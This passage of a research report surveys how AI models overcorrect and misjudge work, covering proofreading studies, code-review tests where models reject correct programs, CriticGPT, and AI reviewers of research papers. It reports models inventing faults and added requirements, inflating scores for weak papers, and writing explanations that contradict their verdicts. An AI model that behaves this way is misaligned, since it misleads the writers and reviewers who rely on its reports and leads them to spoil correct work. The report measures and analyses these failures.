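The figures for adjectives may rest on very few cases, since nine false edits out of 17 would give 52.9%. The pattern is still plausible, because most words have one accepted spelling, while a sentence usually works with or without an adjective. The writer of the library paragraph should therefore be more willing to accept a correction to "recieved" than advice to delete a comma.

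### Text with nothing to correct

F0.5 is not very useful for text without errors, because precision is zero whether a model makes one false edit or fifty. Kai and colleagues instead counted edits per 100 characters. Their error-free paragraphs came from Chinese texts on current affairs, finance, law and medicine. Their published proofreading prompts instruct the model to change only clear errors, leave doubtful cases alone and return an empty list if it finds nothing wrong.

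Working from a prompt alone, four large models made 0.33 to 0.46 edits per 100 characters of clean text, or roughly one and a half to two false corrections per paragraph at the data's average length of 466 characters. In paragraphs with planted language errors, the same models made 0.50 to 0.62 edits per 100 characters, when 0.47 would have been correct. They therefore edited clean text only 26% to 42% less than text with errors.

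The models' precision on the paragraphs with errors implies about 0.24 to 0.33 false edits per 100 characters there, fewer than in the clean paragraphs. Models seem to find something else to change when they have no real errors to report. Kai and colleagues suggest that models look for things to modify to complete the task, much as ChatGPT kept adding to its list of mistakes in ANIAT's post.

They also warn that proofreading a text twice makes overcorrection worse, because the second round starts with cleaner text. Their figures only partly support this. They compared correcting language and facts in separate rounds with correcting both at once, using web searches in each case. On clean text, Kimi K2.5 made 0.68 edits per 100 characters with separate rounds and 0.30 with a single round. But the difference was small for DeepSeek-V3.2 (1.15 and 1.09) and Qwen3-235B (0.95 and 0.96).

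*M-GATE* tested 53 models on single sentences in 30 languages, asking whether each sentence had any grammar or spelling issues and allowing only "Yes" or "No" as an answer. The models accepted faulty sentences more often than they rejected correct ones. Professional linguists had written the sentences to trick models, and in most languages they found it harder to write correct sentences that models would reject than faulty ones that models would accept. Still, in a pool of sentences kept out of the live test, at least two of five models had wrongly rejected 35% of the correct ones. Because the linguists were trying to fool the models, this figure does not estimate how often models reject ordinary sentences.

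The results may differ because the errors in *M-GATE* were unusually hard to spot, so models missed many of them. The form of the question may also matter, because "no" fully answers a question about one sentence, while a request to proofread a paragraph implies that there are corrections to make. The two tests used different texts and mostly different languages, so they can't show which explanation is right.

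### Are the reference answers to blame?

Some apparent overcorrection may be a fault of the tests. In *Does Correction Remain A Problem For Large Language Models?*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2023) found that standard test data contained awkward sentences, which GPT-3.5 tended to improve. If the reference answer leaves such a sentence unchanged, the score counts the improvement as an error. Zhang and colleagues therefore counted a correction as right if it removed the errors without changing the meaning, even if it reworded other parts of the sentence.

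By that standard, human judges accepted GPT-3.5's corrections of 92.4% of 500 English sentences, or 94.6% when the prompt included examples. The quality of the test data also mattered in Chinese spelling correction. The judges rejected 106 of 1,100 results (9.6%) on a standard test, but only 39 of 1,000 (3.9%) on a test made by the researchers to avoid poorly worded sentences.

Human editors don't agree on a single correct version of a text. *Comparing human and LLM proofreading in L2 writing* cites an experiment in which 14 proofreaders made between 113 and 472 changes to the same essay. A model's edits that differ from one editor's reference might match another's.

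The objection clearly holds when a real error has more than one good correction. "He gave me an advice" could become "He gave me some advice" or "He gave me a piece of advice". If the reference contains only the first correction, the second counts as a false edit and the original error counts as missed.

However, such cases seem to explain only a small part of the problem. Kai and colleagues scored edits twice, once requiring the right correction and once requiring only the right place. Ignoring the correction raised the precision of the four large models by about 4 to 5 percentage points, to between 38% and 50%. At least half of their edits therefore matched no place the annotators had marked, although the scoring was strict about where an error began and ended. While preparing the data, the annotators had checked the models' unexpected suggestions and corrected the text or the answer key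 when a suggestion was sound, so it is less likely that most of the unmatched edits fixed errors they had missed.

The results for Llama 2 support the same conclusion. Training it on grammar correction cut its false edits by more than two thirds on one test without reducing the share of errors it fixed. It may have partly learned the annotators' conventions, but the edits it stopped making were evidently not needed to correct the errors the annotators had marked.

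Zhang and colleagues' standard is also unsuitable when a writer asked only for errors, because it assesses whether the new sentence is acceptable, not whether the old one was wrong. The library paragraph includes the sentence "The council says that fewer people were using the building each year". A model might change this to "According to the council, use of the building was declining every year". The new sentence is grammatical and means the same, so it would pass. A model could get full marks under this standard even if it reworded every sentence in an essay that had no errors.

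A writer who asked for help with awkward phrasing might welcome many of these rewrites, and a low F0.5 would then undervalue the model's work. But if the writer asked only for mistakes to be found, each reworded sentence is another suggestion to check and reject. Running a program can sometimes show that a reviewer was wrong to reject the code, but with prose someone has to decide whether the original sentence was acceptable.

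## False faults and inflated scores in reviews of code and research papers

If a program gives the right output on a thorough set of tests, an AI reviewer that calls it faulty has almost certainly invented the fault. Research papers have no such test, but some conferences publish their human reviewers' scores and comments, so researchers can compare these with a model's.

Human reviews are a weaker standard than tests. *When Your Reviewer is an LLM* (Zhu, Xiong and colleagues, 2025) cites an experiment at NeurIPS, a large AI conference, in which one committee would have rejected about 57% of the papers that another accepted. A model that disagrees with the human reviewers of one paper may therefore be right, but disagreement in the same direction across hundreds of papers is harder to excuse.

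### Correct programs that models rejected

Jin and Chen (2026), in *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?*, gave five models more than 700 short programming tasks from three public test sets, HumanEval, MBPP and QuixBugs. Each task had a written requirement, a correct program and a version with a bug. The models saw one program at a time and had to decide, without running it, whether it met the requirement. The simplest prompt allowed only a yes or no answer, while the fullest also required the models to explain any "no" and to supply a corrected program.

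The table gives the share of correct programs that each model rejected on the two larger test sets.

| Model | HumanEval, yes or no only | HumanEval, with explanation and fix | MBPP, yes or no only | MBPP, with explanation and fix |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 26.2% | 73.2% | 35.9% | 87.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 26.2% | 36.0% | 58.5% | 62.3% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 25.6% | 34.1% | 34.7% | 39.6% |
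| Mistral Small 3.1 | 35.9% | 48.8% | 60.9% | 74.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 57.3% | 84.1% | 74.7% | 88.2% |

None of these models is current. Even the best of them rejected a quarter of the correct programs when it only had to answer yes. The models made the opposite mistake much less often, accepting between 2% and 17% of the buggy programs in the same two sets with the plain request. Some did worse on QuixBugs, a much smaller set, where Mistral accepted 40% of the buggy programs.

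The fuller request made the models more likely to criticise, but not clearly better at telling good programs from bad. On HumanEval, Gemini's rates imply a sensitivity d′ of about 2.0 with either request, while its criterion c falls from −0.36 to −0.60. Claude's d′ on MBPP is about 1.3 with either request. GPT-4o's d′ can't be calculated for every request, because with some of them it accepted no buggy programs. It had accepted only 19 of MBPP's buggy programs to begin with, so the fuller request could catch at most 19 more. That request also led it to reject 267 more correct programs, which is at least 14 new false alarms for each extra bug caught.

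### The reasons models gave

Jin and Chen sorted the explanations for 4,190 false rejections into twelve kinds. The table illustrates five of them with an invented task, writing a function that returns the largest number in a list. In this example, the program under review is correct.

| Kind of reason | Share of false rejections | Invented example |
|---|---|---|
| Logic error | 48.2% | "The comparison does not correctly track the maximum." |
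| Added requirement | 14.1% | "The function should also return the number's position." |
| Boundary error | 13.2% | "The loop stops before the last item." |
| Misread requirement | 11.7% | "The function should return the longest number." |
| Imagined runtime error | Among the remaining 12.8% | "This will crash when it reaches the second item." |

The first kind is the vaguest. The models often reported faulty logic or a missing step without giving an input on which the program would fail. Few complaints were about style, speed or rounding. Most were claims about what the program does, which anyone could have disproved by running it.

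Some of the added requirements may be reasonable readings of an incomplete task. For example, if the task doesn't say what to do with an empty list, a reviewer might fairly expect the program to handle one. Jin and Chen acknowledge that their correct programs may represent only one of several valid readings, so the rejection rates probably include some defensible objections. But an incomplete task doesn't explain why a reviewer would claim that a loop stops early when it actually reaches the last item.

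The models' proposed repairs are further evidence that many of the faults were imaginary. Jin and Chen ran each original program alongside the model's corrected version, and overturned the rejection if the original passed the tests and the correction either behaved identically or failed. They had the model try again when both versions failed. Averaged over the five models, false rejections fell from 54.8% to 16.3% on HumanEval and from 69.0% to 28.9% on MBPP. Many of the repairs must therefore have made no detectable difference or broken a working program. A repair that leaves the program's behaviour unchanged is like a suggested edit to prose that repeats the original wording, but the author can't spot it by comparing the two versions because the text of the program has changed.

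### How a request for a fix leads to a fault

Jin and Chen had already noticed the effect of longer requests in August 2025. For *Uncovering Systematic Failures of LLMs in Verifying Code Against Natural Language Specifications*, they tested three models on correct programs only. GPT-4o judged 52.4% of the HumanEval programs correct when asked only for a verdict, 22.0% when it also had to explain the verdict, and 11.0% when it had to offer a fix too. The decline was smaller for Claude 3.5 Sonnet (78.0% to 67.0%) and Gemini 2.0 Flash (59.1% to 53.0%), and on the other test sets those two sometimes did slightly better when they had to explain.

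The length of the request can't be the whole cause. Another detailed request had GPT-4o describe what the program should do and what it actually does, then compare the two, without asking for a fix. GPT-4o accepted 85.4% of the correct programs. This result needs some caution because the test included no buggy programs, so a model that approved everything would have scored 100%. The two papers also report different baselines for GPT-4o on HumanEval. Given a plain yes-or-no request in both, it rejected 47.6% of the correct programs in the 2025 paper and 26.2% in the 2026 one.

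In the 2026 test, the fullest request told the model to give its verdict first and then, if the answer was no, to explain why and fix the program. The model wrote "no" before it had written any reasoning that could have misled it, so the instructions alone must have shifted the verdict. They asked for further work only if the program was wrong, which may have suggested that it was, much as asking someone to find the mistakes in a paragraph implies that there are some.

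Explanations written after the verdict sometimes contradicted it. GPT-4o, used as a checker, found 61 such contradictions in its own reviews, and in 93% of them the verdict was "no" but the explanation described a program that met the requirement. ChatGPT also listed some mistakes in ANIAT's blog post that its own explanations showed were not mistakes. In 88% of Gemini's 147 contradictions, however, it accepted the program and then described a fault in it.

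### OpenAI's trained critics

A developer can also train a model to find faults. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) describes how OpenAI did this with CriticGPT, a version of GPT-4 that reviewed code written by ChatGPT. Contractors inserted subtle bugs into the code and recorded each one. They then ranked several critiques of the altered code, and OpenAI used the rankings for preference training. Because the contractors knew where the bug was, they were less likely to rank a confident critique highly if it missed the bug.

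CriticGPT caught more of the inserted bugs than experienced contractors, who spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. On code with naturally occurring errors, raters preferred model-written critiques to human ones in 63% of cases. But the models also reported bugs that did not exist, and longer critiques were more likely to include these false reports and trivial complaints.

OpenAI built a way to adjust this trade-off. The system generated 28 candidate critiques and chose the one with the highest value of

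reward score + λ × number of passages criticised

where λ sets how much the system values additional criticisms. Suppose one critique makes two comments and has a reward score of 1.0, while another makes five and scores 0.4. With λ at 0.1 the short critique wins by 1.2 to 0.9, but with λ at 0.3 the long one wins by 1.9 to 1.6. The long critique may include a bug that the short one missed, or it may include three imaginary ones. Raising λ doesn't help the model tell the difference.

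Contractors who started from CriticGPT's comments often deleted some of them. These teams caught about as many bugs as CriticGPT alone and reported fewer invented bugs.

Most of CriticGPT's training examples contained a bug, so it got little training in approving sound code. McAleese and colleagues also tried training on unmodified code, but the contractors agreed less about critiques of that code, and the resulting critics performed worse. Training a reviewer to say that nothing is wrong may be difficult partly because raters find that claim hard to confirm.

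### Weak papers with good scores

Many models score research papers too generously. Zhu and colleagues had GPT-5-mini review 1,441 papers submitted to NeurIPS and ICLR, another AI conference. Its scores averaged 6.86 out of 10, compared with 5.70 from the human reviewers. The gap was widest for weak papers. GPT-5-mini's scores were 2.48 points higher for ICLR papers that human reviewers had given an average of 3.5, but 0.34 points lower for those averaging 7.5.

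Part of that pattern would appear with any second reviewer. Some papers with very low averages happened to get harsh reviewers, and a new reviewer would tend to score those higher. But this can't explain why the average over all the papers rose by more than a point.

Zhu and colleagues set a pass mark of 5, which at least 95% of the accepted ICLR papers had reached with human reviewers. GPT-5-mini passed 479 of 500 rejected papers. The pass mark was deliberately low, so some rejected papers would also have passed with human reviewers, but a reviewer that passes 96% of rejected papers is of little use for screening.

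GPT-5-mini gave scores this generous even though the researchers told it to be critical and gave it an example paper for each score. They also tried leaving out the examples, and telling the model to be a tough evaluator. The table shows the distribution of scores. The averages are calculated from the published percentages.

| Instructions | Score of 3 | Score of 5 | Score of 6 | Score of 8 | Average |
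|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No example papers | 1% | 2% | 31% | 66% | 7.3 |
| Example papers | 3% | 15% | 32% | 50% | 6.8 |
| Tough evaluator | 7% | 13% | 73% | 7% | 5.8 |

The tough evaluator's average score was close to the human average, but it gave nearly three quarters of the papers the same score, so its lower scores were not necessarily more informative.

Whether scores are inflated depends on the model. In *LLM-as-a-Reviewer*, Llama 3.3 70B scored papers between 1.5 and 2.4 points above the human reviewers, depending on the conference, while GPT-5.4 scored ICLR papers about half a point below them. Most of the 12 models also reported more confidence in their reviews than the human reviewers did, and these could include models that gave cautious scores.

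The wording of the reviews differs as much as the scores. *AI-Assisted Peer Review Across Research Communities* (2026) found phrases such as "highly recommend" and "significant contribution" in 47 of 50 reviews of ICLR papers written by a Llama model, 21 of 50 by a Qwen model, 16 of 50 by a GPT model and 44 of 192 by people. The models had not been asked for a recommendation. The Llama model also rarely referred to particular places in the paper, which made it harder for authors to check whether the praise was based on their work. The GPT model cited figures, tables and sections more often than people did.

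### Reviews written with a model's help

Models already affect the scores of real papers, because some human reviewers use them. *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (Sharma, Joachims and Dean, 2026) analysed more than 125,000 paper-review pairs from three AI conferences. It estimated from the vocabulary how much of each text came from a model, and counted a text as model-assisted if the estimate was above 15%.

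Model-assisted reviews of ICLR papers gave higher scores than other reviews, by 0.25 points for papers written without a model and 0.63 for papers written with one. The difference arose because assisted reviewers were lenient towards weak papers in general, and papers written with a model were weaker on average. Unassisted reviewers gave those papers a mean score of 4.15, against 5.12 for the others. Once the researchers controlled for quality, the apparent favouritism towards model-written text disappeared.

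The researchers also had models write whole reviews. The scores fell within such a narrow range that they did not separate good papers from bad. Human reviewers who used a model were much less lenient than the model alone, which resembles OpenAI's result with contractors and CriticGPT.

### Style, confidence and status

*LLM-REVal* (Li, Gu and colleagues, 2025) did find a preference for model-written papers, in a more artificial setting. The researchers took 100 human-written ICLR papers and had DeepSeek models write papers on the same topics. The generated papers looked like ordinary research, but the models predicted the experimental results because running real experiments would have taken too long. An AI reviewer built on DeepSeek-R1 preferred the generated paper in 66% of pairs and the human one in 26%. It would have accepted 78% of the generated papers and 49% of the human ones.

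The researchers asked people to compare the 15 pairs with the largest gaps in score. People preferred the human paper in 56.7% of the comparisons and the generated one in 33.3%. The AI reviewer was most likely to have gone wrong on these pairs, so the figures exaggerate the overall disagreement. A second experiment gives better evidence that style affects scores. When a model polished 40% of the text of human papers, without being asked to change the content, their average score rose from 5.69 to 5.94. Human papers with more negative words in their abstracts, such as those about risks or bias, tended to score lower.

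In *Style over Substance?* (October 2026), Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues isolated one feature of style, how confident a paper sounds. They used 504 recent ICLR papers, half accepted and half rejected. Claude Opus 5 wrote a confident and a cautious version of each paper, under instructions to leave the science unchanged. The cautious versions had 13.6 hedges (words that soften a claim) per thousand words, and the confident ones had 0.8. Six models then reviewed the versions separately.

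All six models scored the confident version higher more often than the cautious one, though many pairs tied. Claude Sonnet 4.6 scored the confident version higher for 40% of the papers and the cautious version higher for 6%. The figures were 20% and 8% for GPT-5.5, and 36% and 27% for Gemini 3.5 Flash. With a pass mark of 4.5, Claude would have accepted the confident version but not the cautious one for 21.0% of the papers, and the reverse for 2.8%. Rewriting the papers to sound more or less like the work of a native English speaker did not significantly change the scores.

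The effect came more from penalising caution than from rewarding confidence. Compared with the original papers, the cautious versions scored lower with all six models, while the confident versions scored higher with only two. Adding hedges to the confident versions also lowered scores more than removing their emphatic words did.

The rewrites may not have kept the science exactly the same. In a sample rewrite of the researchers' own introduction, papers that "also differ" in quality became papers that "invariably differ", a stronger claim. On an automatic check of factual consistency, where 1 is the best score, the cautious versions scored 0.895 and the versions with the hedges removed scored 0.935. Small changes in meaning could explain some of the difference in review scores, though a careful reviewer should hardly prefer the version that claims more on the same evidence.

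Confident wording affected Claude Sonnet 4.6 the most, yet its scores for the original papers agreed with the human reviewers' scores better than the human reviewers agreed with one another (0.882 against 0.835). A reviewer can therefore rank ordinary papers well and still respond to irrelevant wording. Absolute scores also mean little, since GPT-5.5 gave nearly identical papers an average of 3.6 and the open model Qwen3 VL gave them 8.0.

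Authors' names and institutions can also affect reviews. In *Prestige over merit*, Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, a model from 2024, assess the same ten published papers under different invented authors, just as the experiments with student labels used identical essays. The model gave lower quality scores when the author supposedly worked at Bridgewater State University or California State University, Stanislaus than at Harvard or Stanford. Showing any author's identity lowered the rate at which it recommended rejection by 1.7 percentage points, about a quarter of the average rate.

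*Does ChatGPT Ignore Article Retractions and Other Reliability Concerns?* (2025) found that none of 6,510 reports by an older ChatGPT model mentioned that the paper being assessed had been retracted or had known errors. The model might not have known about the retractions, because a retraction notice appears outside the paper's argument. But a reviewer should at least have a chance of finding an error in the paper itself.

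### Severe on code and generous on papers

The contrast between code and papers comes partly from the choice of material. A reviewer that is poor at telling good work from bad would be too harsh on correct programs and too generous to very bad papers, because those are almost the only errors possible with such material. But this doesn't fully explain the contrast. The models wrongly rejected many more correct programs than they wrongly accepted buggy ones, and GPT-5-mini's average score for all the papers, good and weak, was more than a point above the human average.

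Meta's Llama 3.1 8B rejected more correct programs than any other model on the two larger test sets, while its larger Llama 3.3 70B was among the most generous to papers. The contrast between harsh code reviews and generous paper reviews therefore doesn't simply reflect some companies making harsher models than others.

A program with one serious bug fails to meet its requirement, so a reviewer who suspects a bug has good reason to reject it. But every paper has weaknesses, and a reviewer can list several and still recommend it. The form of the verdict adds to this difference, because one imagined fault turns a yes-or-no answer into a rejection but might lower a score on a ten-point scale by only a point or not change it.

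However, asking for a yes-or-no answer doesn't always make models severe. In *M-GATE*, models answered yes-or-no questions about grammar and were more often too lenient than too severe, though the sentences were designed to fool them.

The best-supported explanation is the wording of the request, because two studies, Jin and Chen's and Zhu and colleagues', changed it while keeping the material the same. Asking for a fix raised GPT-4o's false rejections on HumanEval from 26% to 73%, and asking GPT-5-mini to be tough lowered the average score it gave by about a point. Wording can't be the only cause, since even the plainest request led every model to reject many correct programs. None of these studies had one model give both a yes-or-no verdict and a score out of ten on the same programs and papers, which could separate the other explanations.

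### What carries over to prose

The percentages don't apply to feedback on writing, because a short program has a written requirement and a definite result, while most essays have neither. But some of the mistakes in the reviews closely resemble mistakes in feedback on writing.

An AI reviewer can add a requirement to prose as easily as to a program. It might tell the writer of the library paragraph that the first sentence is incomplete because it doesn't give the year the library closed. A local newspaper's readers would not need the year, and grammar doesn't require it. A programmer can point to the written requirements, but a writer who hasn't described the text's readers or purpose leaves the reviewer more room to invent requirements.

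Requests to proofread usually ask for corrections, as Jin and Chen's fullest request did. If the effect is similar in proofreading, asking for a corrected version would produce more false corrections than asking whether each sentence is acceptable. But the effect they found was far stronger in GPT-4o than in Gemini, so its size probably depends on the model.

The preference for confident wording could harm careful writing. The library paragraph says, "The council says that fewer people were using the building each year." A reviewer that penalises caution might prefer the sentence without "The council says that". But the writer knows only what the council said, and the shorter version would present the council's claim as the writer's own.

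The reviews of papers also help explain how one piece of feedback, like the invented review of the library paragraph, can contain both unwarranted praise and spurious corrections. A model can list weaknesses because it was asked to and still give a high score, since the score doesn't have to follow from the list.

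## How often a reported error is real

Most precision figures for proofreading so far come from learners' writing or texts with planted errors. A writer with a fairly clean draft can expect a larger share of reported errors to be false, even from the same model, because the draft has fewer real errors to find.

### The same reviewer on a careless and a careful draft

Suppose a text contains E real errors. An AI reviewer with recall r finds rE of them and also makes F false reports. Then

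precision = rE / (rE + F)

Suppose a reviewer has a recall (r) of 0.9 and makes three false reports (F) on a 10,000-word text. If the text contains 50 errors (E), the reviewer finds 45, so 45 of its 48 reports are real, or 94%. If the text contains two errors, the same reviewer finds 1.8 on average, so only 1.8 of its 4.8 reports are real, or 37.5%. Real and false reports are equally common when rE equals F, which here means a text with about 3.3 errors.

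The same effect appears in CLAIRE, a research system that uses a language model to find facts in Wikipedia that contradict other facts there. The Signpost (2025), a newspaper written by Wikipedia's editors, reports that CLAIRE flagged 44 of 700 randomly chosen facts, and people confirmed 23 contradictions. If the other 21 were false alarms, CLAIRE wrongly flagged only about 3% of the consistent facts. Yet only about half of its flags were right, because contradictory facts were about as rare as false alarms. In an older set of facts from Wikipedia, 7.3% were contradictory. With the same rate of false alarms, about 72% of the flags there would be right if CLAIRE caught every contradiction.

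The formula treats F as fixed, but models can make more false reports on cleaner text, as Kai and colleagues found. In the clearest comparison, where GLM-4.7 could search the web, its precision fell from 72% on paragraphs that needed 0.72 corrections per 100 characters to 64% at 0.47 and 53% at 0.33. Recall rose from 66% to 78% over the same range, so missed errors can't explain the fall. The published figures imply that false edits rose from about 0.20 to 0.32 per 100 characters, and GLM-4.7 made 0.43 on clean text. But the kind of error also varied, since the cleanest of the three groups contained only factual errors and the densest also contained language errors.

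These error densities are high for published writing. Kai and colleagues ran three commercial proofreading products on four million characters of real text and had people check the reported errors. The checkers confirmed an average of 4.06 errors per 10,000 characters in professional texts, mostly from government websites, and 13.62 in online forum posts. Kai and colleagues' own test has about 49 errors per 10,000 characters.

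The four large models in the test, given only a prompt, made at least 33 edits per 10,000 characters of clean text. At that rate, a model that found every confirmed error would have at most 11% precision on the professional texts and 29% on the forum posts. The true figures are probably somewhat higher, because the products missed some errors and the count left out punctuation. Still, precision measured on error-filled paragraphs is a poor predictor of precision on a polished article.

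### Submitting the corrected draft again

Each time a writer corrects a draft and asks for another check, the text has fewer errors. The table continues the example of 10,000 words with 50 errors, assuming that the writer fixes every real error in the feedback and ignores the false reports. Fractions are averages.

| Pass | Errors in the draft | Real reports | False reports | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
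| 1 | 50 | 45 | 3 | 94% |
| 2 | 5 | 4.5 | 3 | 60% |
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.45 | 3 | 13% |

By the third pass, the writer has to reject almost seven false reports for each real error. The second pass may also be less useful than the table suggests, because the model already missed the five remaining errors once, so they are probably harder to find. If the model finds only 30% of them, precision on the second pass is 33%.

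However, the model may repeat the same false reports. A writer who has already decided that the comma after "newspapers" is correct can quickly dismiss the complaint the next time.

A writer who accepts every suggestion has a different problem, since some false corrections will introduce new errors. If q is the share that do, the number of errors after each pass is

new E = (1 − r)E + qF

The number of errors in the draft settles at E = qF/r. If one false correction in three introduces an error, the draft ends up with about 1.1 errors however often the writer resubmits it. On average, the model then finds one real error per pass, and its false corrections introduce another. The writer keeps getting reports, some of them about real errors, and could easily conclude that the draft still needs work.

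Small changes can also build up when the model edits the text itself. *Bridging the Editing Gap in LLMs* (2025) tested models on series of edits, in which each instruction applied to the output of the previous one. Models did substantially worse on these than on single edits, especially with text from Wikipedia, and the paper attributes the decline to small deviations carried from one step to the next. The models were following instructions rather than looking for errors, but a writer who pastes each corrected version back into a chatbot runs a similar risk.

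### One featured article a day

The best-documented trial on well-edited prose also comes from Wikipedia. In *AI finds errors in 90% of Wikipedia's best articles* (December 2025), Tilman Bayer describes asking ChatGPT to find an error in each day's featured article for 31 days. Featured articles make up about 0.1% of Wikipedia and have passed a review by other editors for accuracy, neutrality, completeness and style. Bayer had made more than 50,000 edits to the encyclopedia since 2003.

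Bayer used GPT-5 with extended thinking, which reasons at length and can search the web. Each day he gave it a link to the article and the instruction "Find at least one error in this Wikipedia page". Noam Brown, a researcher at OpenAI, had used the same wording and reported errors on almost every page he read. Bayer checked each claim himself, often after reading up on the subject, and corrected real errors without using ChatGPT's proposed wording.

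He found at least one valid error in 28 of the 31 articles, which is the 90% in his title. But his verdicts on ChatGPT's 56 separate claims were less favourable.

| Bayer's verdict | Claims | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Valid, and he corrected the article | 35 | 63% |
| Valid, but he left the article as it was | 3 | 5% |
| Wrong | 13 | 23% |
| Inconclusive | 4 | 7% |
| Not applicable | 1 | 2% |

ChatGPT's precision was therefore 68%, or 77% if every undecided claim was right. The rate per article is higher because an article counts if at least one claim about it is valid. If each claim independently had a 68% chance of being valid, two claims would have a 90% chance (1 − 0.32²) of including at least one valid one.

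The claims weren't really independent, though. ChatGPT made only one claim about each of 11 articles, and Bayer accepted all 11 claims. He accepted 27 of the 45 claims (60%) about the other 20 articles. ChatGPT's first claim was valid for 24 of the 31 articles, compared with 14 of the 25 later claims, which it often introduced with phrases such as "optional cleanup" or "if you want a second fix". Chance could explain part of the difference because there were so few claims, but a writer might reasonably check the first item on a list more carefully than the last.

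Most of the errors were factual. One article gave a skyscraper 70 floors in one place and 67 in another, apparently because of vandalism that had gone uncorrected for five years. Another said a snooker player had "required four snookers". A human copy editor had introduced that error a week earlier, apparently by misreading "foul" as "four". Other errors were ordinary proofreading mistakes, such as "Bustington" for Burlington.

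### Why thirteen reports were wrong

Bayer calls his notes on the causes incomplete and somewhat speculative. Even so, they show that ChatGPT had several ways of going wrong.

In five of the 13 wrong claims, ChatGPT reported that something was missing or misplaced, but Bayer found it was correct on the page. Wikipedia builds parts of its pages from templates, short codes that software expands into text, and Bayer suspects that OpenAI's software failed to read some of them. ChatGPT reported that an inflation-adjusted price was blank, that a list of musical genres had a double comma and that the translations of two Latin words were missing. In each place, a template supplied text. ChatGPT also placed a magazine issue in the wrong column of a table, which Bayer attributes to a similar fault.

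In the fifth of these claims, ChatGPT complained that a title read "Opinion 16006" when it should have read "16-006", but the hyphen was there. Bayer suggests that ChatGPT either misread the text again or had the difficulty with individual characters that makes models miscount letters. The title as he quotes it appears to contain a non-breaking hyphen, a special character that keeps the number on one line, so the software may have dropped it.

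ChatGPT got a distance wrong for another reason. According to the article on Tell es-Sakan, an archaeological site in Gaza, the site is less than a mile inland. ChatGPT flagged this as wrong and gave the distance as two to three kilometres, which is more than a mile. But it had measured to the point where a river valley meets the sea, not to the nearest coast. The reply included coordinates for both places, which made the mistaken claim look more precise than the article.

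Four claims came from misreading a source or not consulting the right one:

- ChatGPT said that a news report cited for the sales of the game *Terraria* did not support the figure. The report was mostly about another game but mentioned *Terraria*'s 64 million sales.
- It rejected the name of a German award, although the German government uses that name in English.
- It said that a Confederate politician had served in only one session of a congress, perhaps because it misread the notation on another Wikipedia page.
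- It objected to a date for some sieges because the ancient historian Polybius doesn't give one. The article had cited a modern book that does, and ChatGPT may not have had access to it.

In two more cases, ChatGPT misread the article itself. One sentence described astronomical observations "beginning in 1988", and ChatGPT suggested changing the year to 1998, when the results appeared. It also mistook a caption's general description of lettering for the name of a typeface. The remaining claim concerned three unusual spellings of plant names, which Bayer counted together. The cited source used those spellings, so he did not consider them errors, though he thought they should be changed for consistency.

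Anyone could reject the first five claims by looking at the page. Checking most of the others required reading the sources, and one check depended on a printed book. An editor who commented on the experiment thought ChatGPT could be useful for finding contradictions within an article, but would not trust it on subjects where the best sources are books. The editor also doubted that most people would check its claims as thoroughly as Bayer had.

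### One judge

Bayer chose the test, ran it and judged the results, and a few of his verdicts are open to dispute. One concerns an article on the British fourpence coin. The article said that the fourpence and a new threepence of the same diameter "could not co-exist", and ChatGPT called this false because both coins had circulated for about ten years. Bayer found the objection nitpicky but valid. The editor Wehwalt replied that the sentence was never wrong, since it can take time to discover that two things are incompatible. Wehwalt also objected that Bayer's new wording, which said the similarity "may have been a reason" for ending the fourpence, expressed a doubt that the source did not. If Wehwalt is right, ChatGPT's false report led an experienced editor to make a correct article worse.

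Without that claim, the rate per article falls from 90% to 87%, and precision from 68% to 66%. Bayer had left undecided ChatGPT's claim that *People* magazine never officially ranked the actor Chris Pratt second on a list of attractive men, but a reader's comment then appeared to confirm it. A second judge who didn't know Bayer's verdicts would have given a better idea of how much those verdicts depended on him.

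Several editors also called the headline misleading, because it seemed to describe thousands of featured articles when Bayer had tested 31. Those 31 were not a random sample. One editor pointed out that the main page's schedule favours variety and that its articles passed review more recently, on average, than featured articles in general. Even for a random sample of that size, 28 out of 31 would be compatible with a true rate between about 75% and 97%.

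### What "at least one" asks for

Bayer's instruction didn't give ChatGPT the option of answering that an article had no errors, and it never said so. It made two claims about each of the three articles in which Bayer confirmed no errors. He judged three of those six claims wrong and three inconclusive. The need to report something can't explain all the false claims, though. Bayer notes that when ChatGPT made its mistaken claim about the Confederate politician, it had already found a real error in the same article.

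In one example from Yang's experiment, GPT-4o found one of four errors in a passage when it was not told how many there were. When told that the passage contained exactly six, it reported the same error, still missed the other three, and reached six by adding five that the annotator had not marked. One of the five was an unnecessary article before "depression", and the other four were spaces before punctuation marks. Yang says that those spaces did not exist, but Claude also reported such spaces in another passage, so they may have been in the text that the models received.

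"At least one" sets a much lower target, which may have raised ChatGPT's precision. All six models had a higher F0.5 score when Yang understated the number of errors by two than when Yang gave no number. Claude Sonnet 4.6 improved most, from 0.28 to 0.56. A model given a low number may report only the clearest errors. ChatGPT made fewer than two claims per article for Bayer, and a request to list every error might have produced more valid claims but lower precision.

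More demanding instructions can also help a model find real errors. *Do large language models scrutinise what they review?* (2026) tested two models on manuscripts with 145 verified errors. Telling the models to verify the contents raised the share of errors they found from 12.1% to 22.2%. That is an increase of about 83%, so precision would rise only if false reports increased by less than that.

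Bayer had no articles known to be free of errors, so his experiment can't show how many errors ChatGPT would report in a clean one. The three articles without a confirmed error may still contain errors that neither he nor ChatGPT noticed. He also doesn't report asking ChatGPT to check the articles again after he corrected them. In the first round, ChatGPT made an average of 1.23 valid claims per article and 0.58 that he did not confirm. If a second round had produced half as many valid claims and the same number of unconfirmed ones, the share of valid claims would have fallen from 68% to 51%.

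## How the failure rates have changed across model generations

Newer language models correct more of the errors in a text than models from a few months earlier, and their developers report large drops in sycophancy. But the figures for errors leave out most false corrections, and the figures for sycophancy do not measure praise for drafts separately. The two failures also need separate records, because one can improve without the other. For example, a model trained to flatter less may still mark correct commas as errors.

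### How ErrataBench scores a proofreader

ErrataBench, a proofreading test from the company Revise, is a useful record of progress because Revise has republished the results as new models appeared. The test uses about 99,000 words of English in 11 datasets, including novels, legal texts, scientific writing and technical manuals. One language model inserts small mistakes, ranging from swapped letters to awkward phrasing, and another reviews each mistake before it becomes part of the test. A separate file lists every mistake.

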